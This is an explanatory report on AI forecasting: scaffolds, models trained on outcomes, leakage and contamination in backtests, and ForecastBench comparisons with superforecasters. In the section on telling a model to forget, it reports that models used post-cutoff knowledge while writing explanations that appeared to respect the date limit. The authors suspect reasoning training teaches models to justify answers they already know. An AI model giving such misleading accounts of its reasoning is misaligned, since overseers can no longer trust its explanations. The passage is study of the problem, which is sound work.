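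The harder set consisted of 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The system trailed the market price, scoring 0.1258 against 0.1106. Alur and colleagues also tested different underlying models on this set without the supervisor. GPT-4o scored 0.1485, GPT-5 scored 0.1412 and o3 scored 0.1242. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is more than twice the gain from search in the table, though the two were measured on different questions. GPT-5 did worse than the older o3, so a newer model is not always a better forecaster.

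In a live test in August 2025, the system forecast open prediction markets without seeing their prices, and 64 of the markets closed within days. It scored 0.1002 on those, against 0.1111 for the market price, but Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to show which is better. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Removing search had worsened the score much less on the 2024 questions. One likely reason is that o3's training data ended in May 2024 at the latest, so its knowledge was more than a year old by August 2025. The markets that closed within days probably also depended heavily on recent news.

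### Elaborate and simple systems

In January 2026, two very different systems tied for second place on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe both in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, based on their makers' accounts. The system from Cassi, a forecasting company, generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, and collects forecasts from o3 and GPT-5. Another model then reads the reasoning and produces the final forecast. If that forecast differs greatly from a market price, a model reviews it again. This review improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, about as much as search did for Bridgewater's system, but it only works where a market exists. Cassi doesn't use Platt scaling because it finds that current models are already well calibrated.

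The other system, from xAI, gave a preview version of the company's Grok 4.20 model the question and standard tools (web search, search of the social network X, and a Python interpreter), then averaged eight forecasts. The tie shows that a strong model can forecast well with only these tools and averaging. It doesn't show that Cassi's extra steps were useless, because the two entries used different models.

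GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament. Its maker says it runs several news and deep-research services in parallel, has a model read screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve each question, and combines several runs. Metaculus repeats this description but warns that the description doesn't explain why the bot won.

Reliability can matter as much as clever design. The nostreambot ensemble, which includes Grok for its different errors, lost 80 points on one question because of a units mistake, according to its maker (Metaculus, 2026). It lost about 150 points by missing ten questions, so the mistake was about as damaging as missing five. Another bot's worst result, almost twice as bad as its next worst, came from a misunderstanding about which dates a question covered, its maker reports in Metaculus' spring collection of advice.

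### How much a scaffold is worth

In the fall 2025 tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds beat simple baseline bots by 5 to 11 points per question, according to the Metaculus synthesis. Metaculus runs the baselines, which use one search and a short prompt and combine five forecasts. The best available models were improving by about 0.9 points a month at the time, so the advantage equaled roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress. Metaculus puts it at about nine months. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because luck partly determines which bots finish in the top five.

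Scaffolds used to matter less. In the second quarter of 2025, the best baseline finished 2nd of 96 bots, and Metaculus concluded that the underlying model was the most important factor. The best baseline then fell to 14th of 134 in the fall and was in about the same relative position in spring 2026, at 18th of 173. Part of the spring gap may reflect newer models, since entrants could upgrade their bots during the season while Metaculus left its own unchanged.

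Changing the prompt has helped little by comparison. In the Metaculus experiments, no prompt made a weaker model as good as the best ones, and having a model forecast as several different characters brought little or no improvement. Giving models more computation did help. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and high reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the high setting, which lets a model work longer before it answers. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, a gain as large as many of those from scaffolds.

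Metaculus found that recalibrating its own bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 with Platt scaling improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both improvements were statistically significant. But Cassi's experience suggests that newer models may need a different correction or none.

FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts, developed its forecasting agent mostly with backtests. The agent ranked first among 163 bots in the summer 2026 tournament when the company published *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). This is some evidence that improvements found in backtests can carry over to live questions.

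### What bot makers report

Metaculus also surveys bot makers after each season and compares their answers with their bots' scores. From 39 replies for fall 2025, it concluded that scaffolds matter much more once everyone uses a leading model. Several practices were associated with higher scores that season, but most of those associations had weakened or disappeared when Metaculus repeated the analysis in spring 2026 with about 42 bots.

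| Practice | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Spending more hours on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

In spring, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest association with higher scores (+0.42), followed by checking similar questions or markets (+0.34) and scraping web pages (+0.33). Extremizing (−0.30) and averaging several forecasts (−0.19) were associated with lower scores. Metaculus tested 33 features, of which four passed the usual 5% threshold, but none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

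The spring survey doesn't overturn the earlier finding that model choice matters a great deal, but it weakens the case for several scaffolding tricks. It can't settle either point, because these surveys show correlation, not cause. A developer who pays for the newest model may also spend more time fixing bugs. Prize winners had to answer the survey and other entrants did not, so the replies overrepresent successful bots. The negative result for averaging illustrates the problem. Experiments that change only the number of runs, like those of Alur and colleagues, show that averaging helps, but a survey compares different developers' whole systems, and those who don't average may differ in many other ways.

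### Training a model to forecast

A developer can improve the model itself instead of the scaffold around it. The model has to forecast events that happened after its training data ended, but the developer already knows their outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question about such an event several times, the developer scores each answer against the outcome, and training makes the kind of reasoning behind the better answers more likely.

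Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can run and modify, on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with the Brier score as the reward. It then tested the model on questions from the Metaculus tournament of the second quarter of 2025. Training raised the average score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a logarithmic scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. The trained model scored marginally better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

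Mantic's research mattered even more than the training. Without that research and the tools for describing scenarios, the model gained only 3 points from training and never reached 38.6, the score that the version with both had before training.

A weakness of this test is that the training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test questions. The research the model read during training could therefore have mentioned events that helped it on the test. Mantic describes the test questions as unseen but doesn't discuss the overlap.

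OpenForecaster is a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained it mainly on questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. A language model wrote these questions from about 248,000 news articles, and filtering cut the set from 745,000 to 52,000. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

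OpenForecaster gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. A version of the Brier score gives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, reporting that probability gives an expected reward of only 0.01, compared with 0 for giving up. When trained with this reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for each right answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so reporting the true probability is still the best strategy. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

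On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model 15 times its size that was not trained for forecasting. It named the right answer somewhat less often than several larger models, and it did worse than a few of them on Metaculus questions. To avoid leakage, Chandak and colleagues gave all the models only news articles from a fixed archive that were published at least a month before each question resolved. These articles still improved the models' accuracy by 9% to 18%.

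Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models, tested its *Foresight-32B* live on 251 Polymarket questions in July and August 2025. The model is built on the open model Qwen3-32B. According to the company's *Foresight-32B* page, it had a Brier score of 0.199, against 0.205 for o3. A lead that small over 251 questions could easily be luck, but it is still impressive for a small model to keep up with o3.

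Specially trained models may be most useful as members of an ensemble, because training on outcomes can make their errors different from those of commercial models. The best combination of five forecasts Mantic found had two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 hurt the score most, followed by removing the trained model. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were easy to replace because they make similar predictions. But Mantic seems to have chosen the combination on the same questions it used to score it, which favors whichever mix happened to fit those questions. Metaculus noted that, as of May 2026, Mantic had not used this ensemble in a live tournament.

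The closest thing to live evidence comes from Torchcast, which combines models it has trained with commercial ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in July 2026 three of its entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions generated from data series. Torchcast also uses its own system of agents to research and analyze each question, so the ranking doesn't show how much the trained models contributed.

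## How do leakage and contamination make model forecasts look too good?

Much of the evidence for better scaffolds and special training comes from backtests. A backtest is fair only if the model knows no more than someone could have known on the forecast date, which is hard to ensure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which published tests may have failed to meet this condition, most of them easy to overlook.

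Even a few leaked answers matter, because the scores of the best forecasters lie close together. Suppose a system is exactly as good as a superforecaster median with a Brier score of 0.111, but learns the answers to a share s of the questions and scores about 0 on those. Its overall score is then (1 − s) × 0.111, and it reaches 0.108 when

s = 1 − 0.108 ÷ 0.111 = 0.027.

Leaks on 2.7% of the questions, or about 13 in a set of 498, would make Bridgewater's system look better than the superforecasters. This estimate uses the rounded scores of the system and the superforecaster median in the backtest by Alur and colleagues. If the leaks fall on questions where the system would otherwise have forecast 50%, each one lowers the Brier score on that question by 0.25 instead of 0.111, and leaks on 1.2% of the questions are enough.

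### Outcomes in the training data

A model can score well on a past question because its training data included the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, isolated this effect by comparing two models on the same Metaculus questions from the last quarter of 2024. The training data of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ended in September 2024, before the outcomes, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ran to about the end of the year. DeepSeek had the better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions almost certainly came from knowing outcomes. Each model's score also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. If harder questions had caused these drops, both models would have worsened at the same time.

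Douven found the same pattern in models that answered without web search. GPT-5.2 was on the right side of 50% for 78% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and for 51% of the later ones. For the 11 of his 15 models that he could compare this way, accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on the older questions.

Contamination distorts comparisons between models, because the newest models' training data includes the most outcomes. On Douven's original 208 questions, the mean forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten commercial ones. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was only 8.9%. Douven had added 46 of those 94, so a different mix of questions might explain part of the change, but on the 48 from the original set, the gap was still only 13.4%.

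The models also ranked differently on the two sets. The correlation between the rankings was 0.53, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 2nd to 9th and the small Llama 3.1 8B rising from 14th to 6th. Some of this change is noise, since 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably. On the clean questions, both the small models (0.340) and the commercial ones (0.312) did worse than a constant 50% forecast, so the narrow gap between them doesn't show that small models generally forecast almost as well as large ones.

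Douven also tested whether the models could match the prediction market when it had no later news than they did, by scoring the market price on each model's cutoff date. The models did worse, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's, even though contamination could only have helped them. The dates match imperfectly for the newest models. Three quarters of the questions had already resolved by August 2025, the cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the "matched" price was usually a closing price. The comparison is better for the GPT models, because only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved by their cutoff in September 2024. Their scores were 1.6 to 1.7 times as high as the market's.

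### Unreliable cutoff dates

Researchers usually guard against contamination by testing a model only on events after its stated knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. The date may describe only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then uses newer material, such as people's ratings of the model's answers, which can give the model some knowledge of later events.

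In one reported test, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023 was asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that it knew of no meeting. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the city. This doesn't prove that the model had learned about events after its stated cutoff, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible November meeting and the model could have guessed. Instructions can also reveal later facts directly. Those in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly told a model with a cutoff of November 2024 that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

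Papers sometimes report a model's training cutoff inconsistently. Alur and colleagues put o3's cutoff at May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates precede their oldest question set, from July 2024, but the later one leaves a margin of less than two months. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in their comparison on prediction markets, had training data up to March 2025, while the earliest forecasts were supposed to date from 1 January 2025. The markets closed in April and May, so the training data can't have included the outcomes, but it may have included up to three months of news that was unavailable to a forecaster in January.

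Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months after the stated training cutoff. The model's release date is a safer limit, since most developers give a model a new version number if they change it after release. Either rule leaves fewer questions for the newest models, which people most want to test.

### Search results from the future

Most backtests let the model search the web but ask the search engine for pages published before the date of the forecast. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they fetched about 100 pages with Google's filter set to the day the question opened, and a language model rated how much each page revealed. A third of the pages contained information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave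 strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41% at least one page stated the outcome. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The filters don't reliably keep out later information, though a system that reads ten pages per question would come across fewer leaks than one that reads 100.

Later information gets in by several routes:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 came up in a search limited to before November 2021. Its editors had kept adding launches until 2023, which answered a question about North Korean missile tests.
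- **Surrounding material.** An article from 2016 on the same subject was itself unchanged, but the page displayed a link to a story about a launch in December 2023. Alur and colleagues found a similar problem with a live share-price display, which gave their system a price from July 2025 in a search limited to July 2024.
- **Wrong dates.** One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
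- **Missing events.** A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had begun by 2024.

A search engine can leak information even if every page is old and unedited, because it ranks old pages with current software. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. They can't prove that hindsight caused this ranking, but if it did, filtering individual pages would not remove the leak.

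El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much leaks improve forecasts by having gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 with different sets of pages. Each question had at least one page that revealed the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only leak-free pages, and 0.108 with only pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer itself. Using only leaked pages is close to a worst case, because a real system would get a few leaked pages among many clean ones. Even so, the leaks removed only 56% of the error. At that rate, the share of leaked questions needed to turn 0.111 into 0.108 rises from 2.7% to nearly 5%.

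Alur and colleagues found far fewer leaks in their own system, estimating that 1.65% of its search results contained later information. They used different search services, and their judge examined short extracts instead of whole pages. The 1.65% can't be compared with the 2.7% in the example above, because the first is a share of search results and the second is a share of questions. Each forecast uses many search results, so if each question drew on ten and leaks occurred at random, leaks in 1.65% of results would affect about 15% of questions, although most of those leaks would not settle the answer.

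They therefore checked directly how much leaks affected the score. Removing every response that a language model had flagged as a possible leak changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. Both changes are small compared with the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecaster median, so leaks probably don't account for most of that lead. The check is imperfect, though, because the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found by hand in a sample of 502 responses.

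Leakage was much worse when Alur and colleagues ran their system with gpt-oss-120b in the same test. It scored 0.1076 on the prediction-market questions, better than the market price (0.1106) and every other model they tried. But 17% of its news queries had returned leaked information, and those queries affected 57% of the questions, so they called the score a mirage and discarded it.

### Questions that give away their answers

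Paleka and colleagues use the term "logical leakage" for cases where a question's presence in a backtest reveals its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if the answer was No.

Some test questions reveal their answers because only one answer could have been known by the time the test was built. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi and colleagues, 2024) used questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could not have resolved No until 2036, so the answer had to be Yes. According to Paleka and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in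 a later set by Tao and colleagues (2025). A model can exploit the flaw only if it realises that the test is a backtest, and nobody has shown how often models do.

A related problem is that questions written after the event can give away their answers. Some researchers have a model turn news reports into questions that someone could supposedly have asked earlier. But news reports mostly describe what happened, and in detail, so a very specific question suggests that the answer is yes. One such question, which nobody would have asked beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Dai and colleagues (2025), whose dataset includes this question, added altered versions of questions with the opposite answer, but even simple classifiers still got more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

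### Tuning on the test questions

A developer who tries many prompts, models and corrections on one set of questions, and keeps whatever scores best, will partly fit chance features of that set. When Alur and colleagues fitted their Platt scaling correction on the 498 test questions themselves, leaving out one question at a time, their system scored 0.1071, compared with 0.1104 when they fitted it on older questions. The 0.0033 difference is almost as large as the system's lead over the superforecasters. Their main result avoids this problem because it uses a multiplier fixed in advance.

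Training a model on past events raises the same problem, and it is harder to avoid there. If one training question is about who won an election, the model can use the answer on a question it sees later in training about who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model always practises on events that happened shortly after those it has just learned about, so it gets little practice at forecasting further ahead.

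### Telling a model to forget

Since clean questions are scarce, some researchers use old questions and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) discusses this practice in macroeconomics, where economists want to test models on decades of past data.

Li and colleagues tested whether models can ignore what they learned after a given date when told to. They gave nine models about 200 Metaculus questions that had resolved before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs and about 275 that had resolved after all of them. The two sets were about equally hard for people, since the Metaculus community's early forecasts scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones (lower is better). The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. Li and colleagues then told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had fully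 worked, the models would have done as badly on the old questions as on the new ones, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, likely because models have read about elections and wars many times.

Asking the models to reason step by step changed little. More than 98% of their written explanations complied with the date limit, so reading them didn't reveal the problem either. Models trained to reason had the cleanest explanations but a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067. Li and colleagues suspect that such training teaches models to write an acceptable argument for an answer they have already learned, but didn't test this. Occasionally the leak was obvious. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments'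 ratification votes. On a similar question about a space agreement in June 2025, after its cutoff, it estimated 67% from the usual rate of new signatories, and the event didn't happen.

### Two claims from 2024

Halawi and colleagues built one of the first systems to combine news search with several model forecasts. They reported that it came near the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and declares the conflict of interest, called this the best of the four papers it reviewed in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. But it objected to the claim that the system came near the crowd, because the system was 0.03 behind and Halawi and colleagues had elsewhere called a difference of 0.02 a large margin.

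Leaks would mean that the real gap between the system and the crowd is wider than the measured one. If the system had answered the 3.8% of logically leaked questions perfectly, and those questions were of average difficulty, its score on the rest would be 0.186, or 0.037 behind the crowd. Leakage therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the system trailed the crowd, but whether it came "near" the crowd depends on how much leakage the test had.

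In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, made a stronger claim in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Its bot, FiveThirtyNine, gave GPT-4o a prompt and news articles found by date-limited search. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the bot was 87.7% accurate, plus or minus 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. Its Brier score of 0.0999 was worse than the crowd's 0.0952, and it moved ahead only after Platt scaling improved its score to 0.0934. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same correction.

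By the arithmetic at the start of this section, leaks on 1.9% of the 177 questions, or three or four of them, could produce a lead of that size. Critics soon found possible sources of leaks. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with the date limit set to October 2023, because the announcement had used a similar question as its example. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's program did check for tags recording when a page had last changed, but doubted that those tags were reliable.

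Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier paper, ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat a constant forecast of 50%. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Phan and colleagues had relied on a cutoff of October 2023, which could mean that the model's data ended at either the start or the end of that month.

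Halawi used the same search code, so any leaks through search would have remained, but they were not enough to keep the bot level with the crowd. Contamination could explain the difference between the two tests. So could luck, since a lead worth three or four questions could easily disappear on a new set. One reader wanted somebody else to check the replication. Others spotted mistakes without needing outcome data. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, although anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. A Metaculus employee offered to pay the running costs if the team entered its bot in a live tournament.

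### What a sound backtest needs

Paleka and colleagues concede that they have no proof that any particular system's score would fall in a cleaner test, but they argue that nobody can tell from the published results. Researchers can remove much of the doubt by choosing questions that people wrote before the outcomes existed and that resolve after the model's release. They should also be able to verify every possible answer by the day of the test, not only the one that occurred.

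The most reliable way to prevent leakage through search is to use a fixed archive. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays resolved Polymarket questions using a frozen copy of public Reddit posts, and the model can read only posts from before the chosen date. Its forecast is scored against the outcome and against the market price on that same date, so the price reflects no later information than the model can read. Reddit holds much less information than the whole web, so the test may understate what a system with full search could do.

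Another approach is to search the live web and filter the results. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a language model that checks each page and blocks any that postdate the cutoff or reveal the answer. Such a filter will miss some leaks, as Alur and colleagues' did. Filtering can also bias the remaining evidence. For example, if an article argued before an election that the eventual loser would win, and its editors later added the result, the filter would remove misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh. A filter also can't undo hindsight in the search ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest avoiding that problem with simple keyword matching or older search models, which would find fewer useful pages.

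The researcher should tune prompts and corrections on separate questions and apply the same corrections to the human forecasts as to the model's. Using questions from several separate periods also helps, because one surprising event can decide the answers to many questions from the same period. To find any remaining leaks, the researcher can look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's cutoff, as Li and colleagues did, and have people read a sample of the search results, since reading the model's explanations isn't enough.

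### What live tests leave open

A live test removes all these leaks, but choosing a winner after seeing the scores still biases the result. Suppose a team enters ten equally good bots in a tournament, and the luck in each bot's average score has a standard deviation of 1.85 points, roughly the uncertainty in Metaculus' comparison of bots and Pros in spring 2026. If the bots' luck were independent, the top scorer would on average finish 2.8 points above its true level. One team's bots tend to make similar forecasts, so their luck is correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the top scorer would still finish about 1.3 points too high on average, as much as the whole gap between the bot team and the Pros that season.

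Bold guesses can also make a forecaster look too good when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 facing many questions whose answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. Suppose each event has an 80% chance if one candidate wins and a 20% chance if the other does, and the candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win says 80% every time, and can expect to score 0.16 if that candidate wins and 0.52 if not. The gambler's average is worse, at 0.34, but the gambler has an even chance of beating every honest rival. A team with two entries could assume a different winner in each, and one of them would be almost certain to look excellent. The winner of a human forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to aiming for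 first place rather than accuracy on each question. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models behave this way.

Metaculus uses separate qualifying questions, which protect its comparison with the Pros from this bias, but a leaderboard that lists every entry lacks this protection. The best of several entries from one team, such as Torchcast's three on ForecastBench, tends to owe more to luck than a team's only entry would. A team can avoid this by naming its main entry in advance or reporting the average of all its entries. Testing the winner again on new questions also works if its developer hasn't changed it in the meantime.

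## Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench?

On ForecastBench, a live test that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024, the best AI systems now score about as well as superforecasters did in July 2024. But none of these systems has answered the same questions live. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. In mid-November Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, was still citing its July announcement as the evidence.

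### How a round works

Every night, the institute's software collects questions from nine sources. Four are platforms where people forecast or trade (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative), and they supply market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other five are data sources, including Wikipedia, the economic database FRED, and ACLED, which records political violence and protests. Templates turn their data into dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given 30 days than its recent average.

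*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes a forecasting round that repeats every two weeks. Ten days before each deadline, the software samples 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. It publishes them at midnight on the final day, and teams have 24 hours to submit their forecasts. The ten days leave time to survey human forecasters on the same questions, and the 24-hour limit makes it hard for a team to answer 500 questions by hand. Teams give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. The institute publishes each team's forecasts the next day and updates the scores every night as outcomes arrive.

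Karger and colleagues originally designed larger rounds of 1,000 questions, half of which paired two events and asked for the probability of every combination, such as a stock market record together with a recession. Models did badly on these. Including them widened the gap between superforecasters and the best model to 0.054 on the Brier score, even though Karger and colleagues had estimated the human answers crudely, by treating the two events as independent. Current rounds leave out the combinations, so they no longer test a known weakness of the 2024 models.

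Results appear on three leaderboards:

- **The baseline board** ranks models without tools, news or market prices. It shows how fast the models themselves are improving. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire this board.
- **The preliminary board** ranks new entries on dataset questions alone, once at least 225 of their forecasts have resolved. This usually takes about ten days.
- **The tournament board** allows any method and covers both kinds of question. An entry appears there 50 days after it was due, and its overall score is the plain average of its market score and its dataset score.

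The institute chose 50 days because rankings are unstable before then, but they still move afterwards. According to Dominus, the institute found that only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions at 50 days stay there.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench corrects each raw Brier score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a forecasting system, gives the formula:

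adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions.

On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the price is 40%, a forecaster says 20%, and the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.04 and the price's is 0.16, so the difference is −0.12, meaning the forecaster did better than the market. If the event does happen, the difference is 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28, meaning the forecaster did worse.

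Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model treats each Brier score as the sum of the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty, and estimates all the skills and difficulties together. This allows comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions. Suppose model A answered the superforecasters' questions in 2024 and scored 0.03 worse than they did. In 2025, models A and B answer the same new questions, and B scores 0.02 better than A. The statistical model then estimates that B is 0.01 worse than the superforecasters, even though B answered none of their questions.

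The chain is valid only if model A was equally good in both years. Models without access to news get worse as their knowledge ages, so the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore requires a chain of several models, and each link adds some error. If each link had a standard error of 0.005, a chain of three would have a standard error of about 0.009.

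The method works well in simulations where the true ranking is known. Dominus reports that the institute found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the true ranking and the one based on adjusted scores, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But a simulation can't show whether a real forecaster's skill stayed constant for two years.

Index values from different dates can't be compared because the last term of the formula, the average difficulty, changes over time. On market questions, it rose from about 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August, and this rise alone lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6.

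The gap between two forecasters also changes. In April, the best AI entry on market questions had an index of 75.8, 4.5 points below the superforecasters. Under the August average, the same forecasts would have put it only about 3.8 points behind, so someone comparing the two leaderboards would have seen a smaller gap even though the forecasts had not improved.

### From a clear human lead to a near tie

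In July 2024, Karger and colleagues put the same 200 questions to 500 members of the public, 39 superforecasters and 17 language models. The members of the public, recruited online, each answered 20 questions in an hour, while the superforecasters had nine days. They tested the models with several prompts. The superforecasters' median forecast was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

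Both differences from the superforecasters were significant (p below 0.001), even though the 95% intervals overlapped, from 0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and from 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude. The intervals are wide mainly because some questions are much harder than others. Hard questions worsen everyone's scores, so comparing scores question by question removes most of that noise. This isn't possible in the later comparisons, where the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions.

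Superforecasters beat the 2024 models on dataset questions, which made up half the test, scoring 0.118 to Claude's 0.138 (lower is better). The public median was 0.153, already behind Claude. The superforecasters' lead was larger on market questions, where they scored 0.074 to Claude's 0.107, although Claude could see the crowd's forecast. Part of that lead measures agreement with other people, because Karger and colleagues scored questions that were still open against the crowd's latest forecast.

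By October 2025, the gap had narrowed, with superforecasters scoring 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scoring 0.101 (lower is better). GPT-4.5 had copied some of its market forecasts from the prices in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. If past results are extrapolated linearly, the best models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

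In March 2026, when Cassi and xAI shared the best AI score, Kučinskas and colleagues projected parity in May 2027, later than the previous projection. Two months of the difference came from the change to the Brier Index, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. They saw no strong reason to think that progress is straighter on either scale, so the projected date depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

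| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Raw Brier score, same questions | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Adjusted Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index, all questions | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 |

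AI systems first matched superforecasters on dataset questions. In March 2026, four entries from Google DeepMind ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved, and Good Judgment called the result noise in a small sample. That was a fair reading at the time, but 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board by mid-July. The Forecasting Research Institute dates parity on dataset questions to May 2026, a month earlier than expected from the October 2025 trend line.

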